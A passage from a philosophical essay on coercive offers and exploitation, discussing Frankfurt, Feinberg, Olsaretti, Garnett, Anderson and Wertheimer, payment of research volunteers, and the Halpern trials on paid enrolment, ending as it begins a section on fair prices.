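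Frankfurt could agree, because on his account a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim cannot resist and would prefer not to be moved by. His example is a person so terrified of bees that they give in to the threat of a sting, even when they think it would be more reasonable to be stung. An offer can also coerce someone who cannot resist a chance of fame but hates wanting it.

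This second test gives a different result for the swimmer. A swimmer who calmly decides that life is worth more than money acts on a motive they fully accept, so the boat owner has threatened them without coercing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, the conditions of dependence, need and exploitation seem to disappear from this later and more influential part of the essay. Frankfurt even treats a man who avoids a road because someone will start an avalanche there as no less free than a man who avoids it because of a natural avalanche. That may be right about the man's freedom, but it doesn't help us decide what one person has done to another.

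Lyons's own formula, from 1975, makes reluctance a condition. If P proposes to give Q some benefit in return for something, the proposal is coercive when:

- Q is reluctant to make the trade and has reason to be, and
- Q knows either that they are entitled to the benefit from P on easier terms, or that P would ordinarily have given it on easier terms.

This formula covers a swimmer who knows that passers-by owe the drowning a rescue, but not one who grew up wrongly believing that rescuers may charge whatever they like. Lyons accepts that an offer may wrong such a person without coercing them. This is awkward because it implies that people who have learned to expect nothing are harder to coerce.

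The formula also covers too much, since it has no condition of need. Suppose a baker who usually charges $20 for a cake sees that a customer has guests arriving and asks $25. The customer knows the usual price and is reluctant, with good reason. Under the formula, the baker would be coercing the customer, though Frankfurt's condition of need would rule the case out. Onora O'Neill remarked that theorists who propose analyses of coercion "are promptly refuted by rival theorists", and cited as an example a later essay by Lyons called "The Last Word on Coercive Offers …(?)".

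### The millionaire and the sick child

Joel Feinberg's best-known case, in *Harm to Self* (1986), is also a counterexample to Lyons's formula if Feinberg is right that the offer in it is coercive. A woman's child will die without an operation she can't afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for six months. She has no right to his money, and he would not ordinarily have paid for a stranger's child, so Lyons's second condition fails. Zimmerman's prevention condition fails too, because the millionaire neither made the child ill nor kept the mother from finding the money elsewhere.

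*Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a course handout on Feinberg, explains the reasoning with his picture of a railway. Before the offer, the mother is on a track that leads only to her child's death. The millionaire builds a second track that leads where he wants her to go. She now has two possible destinations instead of one, so her freedom has increased on balance. But she could not accept her child's death, so she has only one real choice. Under Feinberg's general definition, which Kiener quotes, an offer coerces if it rearranges someone's options so that the person "has no choice" but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

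Feinberg held that an offer can be both coercive and "freedom-enhancing." The millionaire's offer gives the mother an additional option overall, but his terms still exclude the one she most wants, which is to refuse him and save her child.

In Feinberg's analysis of threats, the coercer must have actively intervened to stop the victim from both refusing the demand and escaping the harm. A gunman does this, since his victim could have kept both wallet and life before he intervened. But the mother had no such option before the millionaire arrived. He could have given her one by paying for the operation and asking for nothing, and he only declines to do so. To call this coercion, Feinberg has to treat declining to give someone an option as if it were taking one away.

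In Lyons's example, a banker tells a woman who has fallen behind on her mortgage that he will foreclose unless she sleeps with him. If she refuses, the banker himself will take her house, whereas the millionaire will do nothing if he is refused. Yet the two women may feel the same desperation and disgust. The cases are very different if coercion depends on what the proposer does, but if it depends on how a proposal constrains the recipient's will, it is hard to see why the banker coerces and the millionaire doesn't.

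On Feinberg's view, coercion makes consent less voluntary by degrees, but consent either has a given legal or moral effect or lacks it. How voluntary it must be depends on the effect in question. The mother's consent is voluntary enough to give the millionaire a defence to a charge of rape, but not voluntary enough to make the agreement binding, so he could not sue her if she broke it. According to the handout, the verdict on the criminal charge looks dated.

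We can accept Feinberg's distinction without accepting both verdicts. A criminal court would be deciding whether to punish the millionaire for something the mother agreed to, while a court enforcing the contract would be making her go through with it. It is reasonable to require that her agreement be more voluntary before enforcing the contract than before declining to punish him.

Feinberg also distinguishes the pressure of circumstances from pressure that the other party wrongfully created. He holds that illness and poverty don't ordinarily invalidate a person's consent. His exception is a chemical company that creates a danger, which leads homeowners to sell their houses to the company to escape it. So a proposer can coerce someone without having caused their need, but wrongfully causing it can still affect whether the consent is valid.

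### Generous offers

Feinberg, much like Zimmerman, measures pressure by how much more the recipient would lose by refusing than by complying. Suppose the swimmer would lose 100 units by drowning, 40 by giving up their savings, and 1 by paying for the fuel. The pressure to accept is then 60 for the extortionate rescue and 99 for the fair one, so the boat owner would increase the pressure by lowering the price.

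Pressure alone therefore can't make a rescue offer coercive. Feinberg could reply that coercion forces a choice between two unwelcome options, and that nobody much minds paying $50 to stay alive. This would explain why the $50 rescue isn't coercive, but it doesn't cover generous offers that still require something unpleasant.

Garnett describes a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, because he has no other possible source of income. If the buyer paid $1 million instead, the man would still rather keep his kidney, and he still couldn't afford to refuse. By Feinberg's definition, the buyer coerces him at either price. Bioethicists face a similar question when researchers pay poor people to take part in trials.

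Frankfurt's condition of improper advantage gives the more comfortable answer that the offer is not coercive, since $1 million is presumably not an unfair price. Lyons's formula gives the same answer, assuming that the man is not entitled to the money and that the buyer would not ordinarily have given it to him on easier terms. But if raising the price is enough to make an offer non-coercive, then calling an offer coercive adds little to calling it exploitative. Anyone who wants to treat coercion and exploitation as different complaints must either accept that generous offers can be coercive or, like Zimmerman, consider what the proposer did before making the offer.

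Anderson's encyclopedia entry raises a related problem about people who are not in need. If pressure is what makes an offer coercive, an extremely tempting offer may coerce someone who is already comfortable. But it would be odd to say that a company coerced a contented executive by offering an enormous salary. We can avoid this result by counting an offer as coercive only if refusing it would leave the person in an unacceptable situation.

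### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because no alternative is acceptable. Her example is Martha, who lives in a city in the middle of a desert. Nobody stops Martha from leaving, but she knows that she would die on the way. She stays for that reason, so she does not stay voluntarily, even though she is free to go.

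Olsaretti contrasts her with Wendy, whose city has an electrified fence around it. Wendy is not free to leave, but she has everything she wants there and no wish to go, so she stays voluntarily. Someone who stayed in the desert city because they loved it would also be staying voluntarily. Whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person makes it, not just on how many options they have.

According to Kiener, Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs to decide which alternatives are acceptable, and regards this standard as morally neutral. She can therefore reply to Nozick that a worker who takes a terrible job to avoid starving does not choose voluntarily, even if everyone else acted within their rights.

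The test also distinguishes some generous offers from harsh ones. Suppose a hungry person is offered a job so good that they would have chosen it over several decent ones. If they take it for its merits, the choice is voluntary. It is not voluntary if the same person takes a miserable job only because there is nothing else. In the case of the $1 million kidney, we would need to know whether the man would have sold it if he already had enough to live on.

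Medical consent poses a problem for the view that involuntary consent is always invalid. A patient with a burst appendix agrees to an operation because the only alternative is likely to be death. By Olsaretti's test, this choice is not voluntary. Yet the patient's consent seems valid, and a surgeon who operated without it would wrong the patient. If all involuntary consent were invalid, people could not authorise the operations they most need.

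Olsaretti can avoid this conclusion by denying that valid consent must be voluntary in her sense. Garnett's discussion of her work suggests how. The idea of voluntariness can help to describe a life that someone has freely chosen, to decide when a person should bear the consequences of a choice, and to identify wrongful interference by others. Olsaretti is mostly concerned with the second of these uses. Suppose a patient agrees to have a leg amputated to save their life. It would be harsh to say that they must pay all the costs of their disability because they chose the operation, but the surgeon still had permission to perform it.

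This reply seems right, but it weakens the argument about wages. If an involuntary choice can still give valid permission, showing that a worker took a job involuntarily doesn't show that the contract is void or that the employer wronged the worker. Garnett makes a similar point against Olsaretti. Libertarians most need to defend the claim that nobody has wronged people who do badly under capitalism, and they can still make that claim while admitting that those people had no acceptable alternative.

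### Serving someone else's purposes

Garnett's own account separates coercion as a wrong from coercion as something bad for the person who suffers it. For the wrong, he accepts that we must look at people's rights. The bad is subjection to a "foreign will", meaning that someone has to serve another person's purposes in place of their own. In the kind of case that involves threats and offers, A subjects B in this way when B does something and:

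1. B does it because B believes it is the only available way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
2. A has acted to get B to do it, by helping to make that belief true or, if it is false, by helping to cause it.
3. The considerations that move A are not all ones that also move B to do it.

A can meet the second condition without having caused the need. The kidney buyer did not make the seller poor, but before the offer, giving up a kidney would not have kept the seller from starving, and now it is the only thing that will. By contrast, someone who only warns a driver about an unsafe bridge does not subject the driver to their will, because the bridge is unsafe with or without the warning.

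Garnett explains the third condition with a case in which one person gives another a painkiller only to relieve their pain. The sufferer takes it for the same reason, so no foreign will is involved. If the giver also wants to test a new drug, and the sufferer doesn't care about the test, then the sufferer serves a foreign will with respect to the testing. This answers the problem about surgery well, since a surgeon who operates only to save the patient shares the patient's reason for the operation, while one who also insists on an experimental technique to advance their career does not.

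Unlike Feinberg, Garnett doesn't need to show that the millionaire closed one of the mother's options. He argues that coercion need not reduce a person's options overall. Suppose a prisoner has grown terrified of life outside. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her unless she escapes, and she does. She now has many more options than she had in prison, but the inmate plainly coerced her. A coercer also need not close even one option. A highwayman's victim might hand over the money without knowing that the highwayman would have died of a heart attack if the victim had refused. Although the victim could have kept both money and life, the highwayman still coerced them.

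Garnett says the man who sells his kidney for $1 million is just as coerced as the man who sells it for $1,000, though it is much harder to say that the buyer exploits the man who gets $1 million. This is easier to accept than Feinberg's similar verdict, because Garnett means only that something bad happens to the seller, which the money may far outweigh. He is not saying that the buyer does anything seriously wrong or that the sale is invalid. Even a boat owner who asks for $50 to refill the tank subjects the swimmer to a foreign will to some extent, since the swimmer has no interest of their own in refilling it.

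On this account, a much stronger party can't stop an offer from being coercive just by improving the price. The offer would stop being coercive if the stronger party helped unconditionally, for the recipient's sake, or if someone else made the recipient an acceptable offer. Garnett accepts that a worker with two acceptable job offers from different employers is not subject to either employer's will. But suppose that two boat owners reach the swimmer together and each demands the same life savings. The swimmer can now survive without paying any particular owner, so neither seems to subject the swimmer to their will, yet the swimmer will lose just as much as before. Garnett suggests that a Marxist might answer the corresponding worry about employers by treating them as a class with something like a will of its own, but this answer is even less plausible for two strangers in boats.

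Garnett also allows that the bad may become a wrong. He draws an analogy with someone who lawfully buys all the land around a neighbour's home, so that the neighbour can't get out. The neighbour may have a right to some minimum freedom of movement, which would limit what the landowner may do with the land. Similarly, people may have a right not to be too completely subject to someone else's will. If so, a party that controls everything another person needs may wrong that person by using its control, even if it would have had the right to make the same offer to someone with other choices.

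### The power behind the offer

Anderson thinks theories of coercion have paid too much attention to the person being pressured. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he describes a bookseller who charges a very high price for a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* to someone who feels that life would be incomplete without it. The customer may be under great pressure, but the bookseller lacks the kind of power that a robber has over a victim.

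*Coercion as enforcement* contrasts the enforcement approach with the more common one of looking for pressure on the victim's will. Anderson develops the first approach further in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010). For Anderson, coercion is the use of an ability to enforce decisions about what someone else will or will not do. The central examples are force and violence, which can stop a person from doing almost anything. The coercer must either create a difference in power, perhaps by picking up a gun, or use an existing one, as a police officer does.

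Power matters partly because carrying out a threat often leaves the coercer worse off. If the victim refuses, a robber gains nothing by shooting and may go to prison for it. The threat is more credible when the robber is so much stronger than the victim that carrying it out would do the robber little harm. Unlike a storm, a coercer can also choose a victim, look for weaknesses and return with a larger demand, and giving in may make the coercer stronger. Theories that treat a proposal as a single fixed choice tend to leave this out.

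Anderson's *Coercion in Employment* extends the idea to economic power. An employer coerces a worker by intentionally using a broad advantage in power to limit what the worker can do, for purposes the employer chooses. The employer may do this through threats, conditions or direct obstruction. A programmer with several good offers has little to fear from dismissal, so the employer lacks the necessary power. An employer has much more power over someone who would lose their home, and perhaps their reference for the next job, if dismissed.

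Anderson does not conclude that every instruction to such a worker is coercive. A business needs its employees to turn up and work, or it will fail, so he attributes these demands to the market and not to the employer's will. A demand for sex serves no such business need. Rules about toilet breaks are harder to classify, and comparing similar firms may help show whether a rule is necessary or just contemptuous.

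Defenders of employers often say that a job offer leaves a worker no worse off than no offer at all. Anderson replies that employers can make such offers on their own terms partly because the state protects their property by force. That protection may be justified, but it doesn't follow that owners may use the power it gives them to impose whatever conditions they like.

In a footnote, Anderson distinguishes employment from most rescues, in which one person is at another's mercy because of misfortune or a foolish decision. This suggests that the passing boat owner does not coerce the swimmer. The millionaire's case is harder because Anderson's account gives reasons on both sides. Misfortune made the child ill, but the law protects the fortune that the mother needs, and the millionaire's demand is as arbitrary as any employer's.

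Joan McGregor's account doesn't require tracing where the stronger party's power came from. According to Anderson's encyclopedia entry, McGregor looks for two features in particular: the weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil. If the stronger party decides to take advantage of this, it coerces. Both the boat owner and the millionaire would then be coercers. This is simpler than Anderson's approach, but it brings back the question of what counts as taking advantage, which for Frankfurt depended on whether the price was fair.

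Anderson holds that a strong party may demand what its work requires, even from someone who cannot easily refuse, but that it coerces when it uses its power to demand more for its own purposes. He also favours limiting that power through a guaranteed minimum income, public health care and a right to a job. If a public hospital would operate on the child for free, the mother could refuse the millionaire without losing anything she needed.

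## Wertheimer's account of exploitation without coercion

Frankfurt held that whether a rescuer coerces a drowning swimmer depends partly on the price the rescuer asks. Alan Wertheimer, a political scientist at the University of Vermont, treated the fairness of the price as a separate question from coercion. In *Coercion* (1987) he argued that a proposal is coercive only if the proposer threatens to wrong the recipient. In *Exploitation* (1996) he argued that a bargain can be wrong even if neither side threatens the other and both gain.

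### Two tests for coercion

Wertheimer developed his account of coercion partly by thinking about plea bargains. A prosecutor proposes that a defendant plead guilty and receive a light sentence, or stand trial and risk a severe one. One critic of plea bargaining compared this to a gunman's proposal to spare someone's life in return for their money, because in both cases the person seems to have no choice.

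In *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, Wertheimer (1983) borrowed two tests from the law of duress in contracts and argued that an agreement is involuntary only if it meets both. The empirical test is whether the other party's proposal compelled the person to agree, and the moral test is whether it was wrong to compel them. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $1,000,000, and the doctor offers $200,000 and threatens a long trial if the patient refuses. The patient is afraid of losing and feels there is no choice but to settle. The settlement is still voluntary, because the doctor does nothing wrong by threatening to fight the case.

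Wertheimer insisted that the two tests are independent. If a proposal were wrong just because the recipient couldn't refuse it, the moral test would add nothing. But this early wording doesn't specify what kind of wrong meets the moral test. Most people think it is wrong to demand a swimmer's life savings for an easy rescue. If any wrong were enough, the boat owner would meet the moral test by asking too much, and every exploitative offer to a desperate person would also be coercive.

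Wertheimer agreed that only particular kinds of wrong count. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett, 2019) quotes a definition of coercion that Wertheimer later wrote with the bioethicist Franklin Miller. Under this definition, the proposer must threaten to violate the recipient's rights, or fail to meet an obligation to them, if they refuse. The recipient must also have no reasonable alternative to accepting. So the boat owner coerces the swimmer only if he would wrong the swimmer by leaving, whatever he charges for staying.

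In *Just Bargains*, Jeffrey Gauthier summarises the 1987 account slightly differently. In his main statement, a proposal is coercive only if *accepting* it would leave the recipient worse off than they have a right to be with respect to the proposer. That can't be quite right, because a gunman who orders someone to take a job at twice the salary they could earn elsewhere still coerces them, even though accepting may leave them better off than they have any right to be. In a footnote explaining Wertheimer's examples, Gauthier instead compares the baseline with what happens if the recipient refuses.

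If a boat owner has no duty to rescue anyone, his proposal still meets the empirical test, because the swimmer has no reasonable alternative to paying. It does not meet the moral test, because if the swimmer refuses, the boat owner will just sail on, as he is entitled to do. Wertheimer compares the swimmer with a patient who must lose a gangrenous leg or die. The surgeon who tells the patient this does not coerce him. A lack of alternatives is therefore not enough for coercion, however harsh the terms.

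### What the rescuer owes

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the boat owner owes the swimmer nothing. In one version of the case in *Coercion*, A proposes to rescue B from drowning for $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on the book, lists three baselines that Wertheimer considers. The statistical and moral baselines correspond to Nozick's expected and morally required courses of events, and the phenomenological baseline is B's situation as B experiences it.

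As in Nozick's framework, A's proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline but, if A owes B a rescue, a threat by the moral baseline. Wertheimer thought neither baseline was right for every purpose. Like Berman, he held that the facts needed to support a claim of coercion depend on what the claim is meant to establish. He even allowed that we may appropriately use the language of coercion about an exploitative offer when we are considering the recipient's actual situation rather than the one they have a right to.

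To decide whether an agreement binds, however, Wertheimer used the moral baseline. His clearest example is a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in distress and demands a large payment before helping. The swimmer is better off with this proposal than if there were no lifeguard, but a lifeguard's job is to rescue people. The demand is therefore a threat to neglect a duty, and the swimmer can say that the lifeguard coerced the payment.

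| Proposal | Reasonable alternative to accepting? | Would the proposer wrong the recipient after a refusal? | Coercion on Wertheimer's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman: hand over your money or die | No | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon: consent to amputation or probably die | No | No | No |
| Lifeguard: pay or drown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passing boat owner: pay or drown | No | Only if he owes a rescue | Only if he owes a rescue |

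Whether the boat owner coerces also depends on the terms on which he owes the rescue. If he must rescue people for nothing, even requiring $50 for fuel in advance is a threat to break his duty. If he must rescue anyone willing to cover his costs, he may insist on the $50 but not on $10,000. In that second case the price does affect whether he coerces, because he may require only his costs.

Wertheimer's account leads to the same conclusions as Zimmerman's about the two island employers, but without the prevention condition. The kidnapper owes the worker passage home, so he threatens to neglect an obligation when he proposes to let the worker starve unless he takes the factory job. The rival employer exploits the worker without coercing him, if he owes the worker nothing. But many people would say that the rival owes a starving man food or a place on the next boat to the mainland, and if they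 are right, the rival coerces the worker too.

By the same condition, a wage offer that a poor worker cannot refuse is not coercive if the employer has no obligation to provide anything better. Socialists and defenders of the free market disagree about whether the employer has that obligation. Zimmerman had complained that a moral definition of coercion makes us settle whether a system is just before we can say whether it coerces anyone. In his 1983 article, Wertheimer presented this as an advantage, because his tests give the structure of voluntariness and people with a minimal or a more demanding view of the state's role can each supply their own account of wrongful proposals. That is reasonable for a court, which must decide who owed what anyway, but it does not answer Zimmerman's complaint.

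Wertheimer's baseline concerns only what the proposer owes. A government may wrong its poorest citizens by failing to provide an income it owes them. An employer who has no such duty still makes them an offer when it proposes a job, even though they would not need the job if the government had provided the income.

### A wrong without a threat

Even if the boat owner has no duty to rescue the swimmer, Wertheimer can still object to the price. He held that A exploits B when A takes advantage of B's vulnerability to gain an unfair share of the benefits, and he judged fairness by the price in a hypothetical competitive market. On this view, the boat owner has taken too much, even though the swimmer gains and validly consents.

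Wertheimer thought critics of exploitation were wrong to look for a defect in the victim's consent. They often do so because it is hard to see how a person can be wronged by something they agreed to and gained from. But the swimmer makes an excellent decision by paying, and the complaint is about how the two parties divide the surplus.

In *Exploitation*, Wertheimer distinguished between how seriously wrong exploitation is, which he called its moral weight, and what follows from the wrong, which he called its moral force. Moral force includes whether others may forbid the bargain, refuse to enforce it or punish the exploiter. Others can have little reason to intervene even when the wrong is grave, because stopping the exchange would hurt the victim most. If the coastguard banned paid rescues and the boat owner would not help for free, the swimmer would drown.

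Conversely, there can be a good case for interfering with a minor wrong. Suppose every employer in a town pays a few pence an hour less than a fair wage, but would keep the same staff if a law made them pay the difference. Each underpayment is a minor wrong, yet there would be a good case for the law. The force of a wrong depends on how the parties would respond to interference, which we can't infer from how serious the wrong is.

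Wertheimer's later examples about sex follow this reasoning. Gauthier reports that Wertheimer thought an employer who demands sex in return for a job makes the applicant worse off than she has a right to be. Employers need workers, so if the law forbids such demands, they will still offer jobs, usually on better terms. Feinberg's millionaire has no similar need to deal with the sick child's mother. If the law forbade his offer, he would probably keep his money and the child would die. Wertheimer judged that the millionaire exploits the mother but violates none of her rights.

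Gauthier objects that Wertheimer takes too much of the mother's situation for granted. He compares her with the patient who has gangrene. The patient would most like to live and keep the leg, but the disease rules this out. The mother would most like to get her child the operation without becoming anyone's mistress, but the price of surgery and the state's refusal to pay for it rule this out. People made those arrangements and could change them. If the mother has a right to health care for her child, Gauthier sees no reason why she should have to settle for her second choice.

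This is a good objection to the health system, but it doesn't show that the millionaire coerces her. A right to health care would normally be a claim against the state. Unless the millionaire also owes the child an operation, he is only proposing to keep money he is allowed to keep.

Gauthier's other argument is about what happens when such bargains become common. Only the very worst off would welcome an offer like the millionaire's, and they are the least able to negotiate. He cites Norman Daniels's claim that a market in dangerous work tends over time to widen the inequalities that made people accept it. Making some bargains impermissible could therefore protect poor people as a group, even if it takes an option away from some of them now.

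Wertheimer had already allowed for this. In a passage from *Exploitation* that Gauthier quotes, he says that there is a case for prohibiting exploitative transactions if permitting them reduces the pressure to remove unjust inequalities. So the two disagree less about principle than about what a prohibition would achieve. Gauthier's prediction may be correct for some markets, but this mother would bear the cost of a ban immediately, and any benefit would go to other people later. (This is different from the puzzle of how the offer could be worse than no offer at all, if the millionaire was free to stay away.)

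### Paying research volunteers

Payments to research volunteers are a good test of Wertheimer's account because those paying have usually done nothing to cause the volunteers' poverty. Millum and Garnett describe a case in which a drug company wants to compare two blood pressure medicines in a country in sub-Saharan Africa where most of the prospective participants live on less than a dollar a day. The study is not excessively risky, and it pays about $100. The local ethics committee will approve it only if the company cuts the payment drastically, because the committee's chair considers $100 coercive.

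Many people who review research would agree with the chair. Wertheimer's 2012 lecture slides, *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, include results from a survey of review board members that he conducted with colleagues. About 65% agreed that payment is coercive if it gets people to take part when they otherwise would not. About 82% agreed that it is coercive if participants feel they have no reasonable alternative because of the payment. Under the first standard, paying a teenager $20 to mow a neighbour's lawn would probably count as coercion too.

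Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, argued from the two tests that payment never coerces. If a poor person turns down the $100, the researchers will leave them as they were, which violates no right and neglects no obligation unless the researchers already owed them the money. The participant may have no reasonable alternative, but that isn't enough for coercion. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy because it is the only chance of survival has no reasonable alternative either, and is not coerced.

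Wertheimer thought that researchers could coerce people in other ways, for example if a doctor threatened to stop treating a patient who refused to join a study. He also accepted that an offer can be an undue inducement, which spoils consent by distorting a person's judgement. Someone might focus so much on the money that they don't properly consider the risks. Showing that an offer has this effect requires evidence about how people reason.

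Wertheimer denied that the argument over what counts as coercion was merely about words, and in his lecture he discussed Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare metabolic disorder who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. The researchers had planned to test the treatment on the patients it was intended for, newborns with a severe and almost always fatal form of the disease, but others persuaded them to use adults, who could consent for themselves. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that the parents of dying infants could not give informed consent because the child's disease coerced them. Wertheimer disagreed. Such parents are desperate, but a disease makes no threats, and if their desperation invalidated their consent, nobody could ever test a treatment on the babies who needed it. The case shows that a mistake about coercion can shift a risk onto someone else, though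 it doesn't show that the original plan would have been safe.

### The case for calling payment coercive

*Coercive offers and research participation* (2010), a commentary on this argument, agreed that Wertheimer and Miller were right to question whether genuine offers can coerce, but held that they needed to say more about cases in which an offer plausibly seems coercive. In a 2019 article, Millum and Garnett explain these cases. They accept that payment does not normally invalidate consent, but add that "coercion" has another meaning, based on Garnett's idea of subjection to a foreign will, in which one person has to serve another's purposes to avoid something unacceptable.

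The $100 offer probably does this. The participants join to escape extreme poverty, and the researchers have made joining a way to escape it and want data about a drug in which the participants may have no interest. By contrast, Millum and Garnett doubt that a $5,000 offer to catch influenza and spend up to ten days under observation coerces American students. Without the money, most students would have to borrow more or take a job they disliked, which is unwelcome but not unacceptable.

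So a small payment can coerce when a payment fifty times larger does not. As in Garnett's kidney case, changing the amount does not change whether the offer coerces, so cutting the payment from $100 to $20 would not help. Millum and Garnett therefore think the committee identified a real problem but chose the wrong remedy. The researchers could instead recruit people who have acceptable alternatives, though this would deny the money to those who need it most. They could look for volunteers who share the aims of the research, or they could pay enough to make up for the loss of freedom.

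Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* (2019), agree about paying more but reject the diagnosis of coercion. They argue that researchers who did not remove anyone's other options have not helped to make the study the only acceptable one. This resembles Zimmerman's prevention condition. On their view, the researchers are making an offer in unfortunate circumstances, and the danger is exploitation. Millum and Garnett reply in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2020) that this misreads them. They say that by offering something better than the existing alternatives, researchers make it true that accepting is the only way to avoid the bad outcome. They are right about the wording of their condition. It is harder to settle whether adding an option in this way counts as "coercion", and they admit that this may be partly a question of correct usage.

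Both sides recommend higher pay, but Millum and Garnett describe a case in which the label would make a practical difference. A study might bring the researchers so little net benefit that even a very low payment gives the participants a fair share of it. The researchers would then not be exploiting them, but might still owe them more than they paid, because the participants had to serve purposes they did not share.

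Alex John London (2019), in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*, objects that research offers to the poor can be coercive even by Wertheimer's definition. If people have a right to autonomy that includes a right not to be subject to another person's will, then researchers who subject the poor to their own purposes violate that right, and their proposal is a disguised threat. Even without such a right, London argues, this kind of unfreedom may taint consent, which has to be free as well as informed. He would keep incentives low, so that people take part because they value the treatment or the research.

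Millum and Garnett answer with the example of a study that offers free HIV treatment to patients who mostly cannot get it elsewhere, in exchange for samples that will help the researchers compare immune disorders. Patients who don't care about the research have to serve its purposes to stay alive. If this violated a right, the study would be impermissible, yet it seems clearly acceptable and even praiseworthy. In response to London's other point, they argue that few decisions are perfectly autonomous, so a theory of consent must specify which imperfections matter.

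The HIV study is a strong counterexample to an absolute right against subjection, but it is less effective against London's broader concern that a just society should not routinely depend on poor people's needs to fill its studies. Danielle Wenner similarly objected that Millum and Garnett allow the powerful to dominate the weak as long as they pay well. Millum and Garnett reply that society should remove the poverty, and that their advice is for researchers who must decide what to do in the meantime.

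Other commentators criticised the two concepts. Anderson wanted to reserve the word "coercion" for cases in which someone deliberately removes another person's acceptable options, and worried that the broader use makes coercion seem less serious. Benjamin Rossi and William Smith held that every kind of coercion implies wrongdoing. Kiener repeated the objection that blackmail is a problem for Wertheimer's rights-based definition, which Millum and Garnett adopted for consent, because the victim may have no right to the blackmailer's silence. Millum and Garnett leave open whether the definition can be defended or whether blackmail leaves consent intact.

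Wertheimer and Miller have won most of what they wanted in the dispute with which the committee began. The usual reason for cutting payments was that large ones invalidate consent, and Millum and Garnett abandon it. But they show that a committee can legitimately worry about desperate participants even when their consent is valid.

### What the recruitment trials tested

Undue inducement remained an objection to large payments, and researchers could test for it. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2021) randomly varied how much they offered people to join two real trials. One compared ways to help people with depression stop smoking, and the other encouraged hospital patients to walk. Physician's Weekly gives the main results.

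| Trial | People invited | Payment offered | Share who consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 654 | $0 / $200 / $500 | 22% / 36% / 47% |
| Walking | 642 | $0 / $100 / $300 | 45% / 48% / 43% |

In the smoking trial, each increase in payment multiplied the odds of consenting by about 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.17). In the walking trial, payment had no significant effect. Halpern's team also tested whether payment was an undue inducement, meaning that it made people's decisions less sensitive to the risks they perceived, or an unjust one, meaning that it disproportionately attracted people with low incomes. The team decided in advance that an odds ratio below 2.0 on either measure would be acceptable. Both trials ruled out odds ratios of 2.0 or more, and the upper confidence limits for income were 1.21 and 1.26.

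Payment size also had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks, how risky they thought the trial was, how well they understood it, or how coerced they felt. These results matter because some ethicists define undue inducement as a distorted perception of risk, which the team's main test did not measure.

In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, an editorial published with the trials, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) questioned the threshold of 2.0. Suppose that, without payment, 40% of people who see little risk enrol and 25% of those who see a high risk do. If payment raised the second figure to 40% and left the first unchanged, Halpern's team would call it an undue inducement. If the second figure had started at 26%, they would not. No experiment can show that this is the right place to draw the line. Halpern's team had acknowledged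 that they had no evidence to guide the choice, and found that they could have lowered the threshold to 1.6 in the smoking trial and 1.8 in the walking trial without changing the conclusion. The result therefore depends less on the exact threshold, but this does not answer the ethical question of how much influence is too much.

The walking trial is weak evidence about risk, since fewer than 10% of its participants thought it carried any risk. Nearly half of the participants in the smoking trial perceived some risk, but neither trial was especially dangerous. Halpern's team recommended relaxing restrictions on payment only for low-risk trials and called for tests in riskier ones.

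The trials provide less evidence about coercion. Wertheimer defines coercion by what the researchers threaten to do, so payment would not coerce anyone even if every poor person had accepted it. On Millum and Garnett's definition, we would need to know whether participants could reasonably say no, and comparing enrolment across income groups does not show this. More than half of the people offered $500 in the smoking trial refused it, so most of them evidently could. But someone who lives on less than a dollar a day would need more than three months to get $100 any other way. The trials included nobody that poor, so they cannot show how such a person would weigh a serious risk against the money.

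That limitation matters for a recent argument against large payments. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (2026) argues that a payment can undermine voluntariness without distorting anyone's judgement, if people who do not want to take part find it irresistible. Halpern's results suggest that most American patients can resist $500, but someone whose children are hungry might be unable to resist a much smaller sum. Wertheimer would reply that such a person has a very good reason to accept, and that withdrawing the money would leave the children hungry.

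In *Payment in challenge studies*, Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020) surveyed 264 people in Britain about studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. About 57% agreed that large payments could force people to take part, but on average respondents thought volunteers should receive around three times the minimum wage, and 92% wanted the payment to reflect the risk.

In a later analysis of Halpern's data, *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. This complicates the idea that attracting disadvantaged people is always a harm. If taking part is a burden, payment may have moved more of it onto a disadvantaged group, but if it is an opportunity that some patients could not otherwise afford, payment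 removed a barrier. Whether it is a burden or an opportunity depends on what the patients gave up and whether the money was a fair return for it.

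## What makes the terms of a bargain unfair

If the boat owner wrongs the swimmer by charging too much, some lower price would presumably have been fair. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways of finding that price. Depending on the method, a fair price for the same rescue could be $50 or almost everything the swimmer owns.

### Equal shares of the surplus

One natural idea is that a fair price divides the surplus equally. If s is the seller's reservation price and b is the buyer's, the fair price is halfway between them:

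p = (s + b) / 2

If a seller values a television at $50 and a buyer values it at $100, dividing the surplus equally gives a price of $75. This rule also seems right for some wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who gains $10 from each hour of a worker's labour. The worker has no other options and needs $2 an hour to survive, so the employer pays $3 and keeps $7 of the $8 surplus. An equal division would mean a wage of $6.

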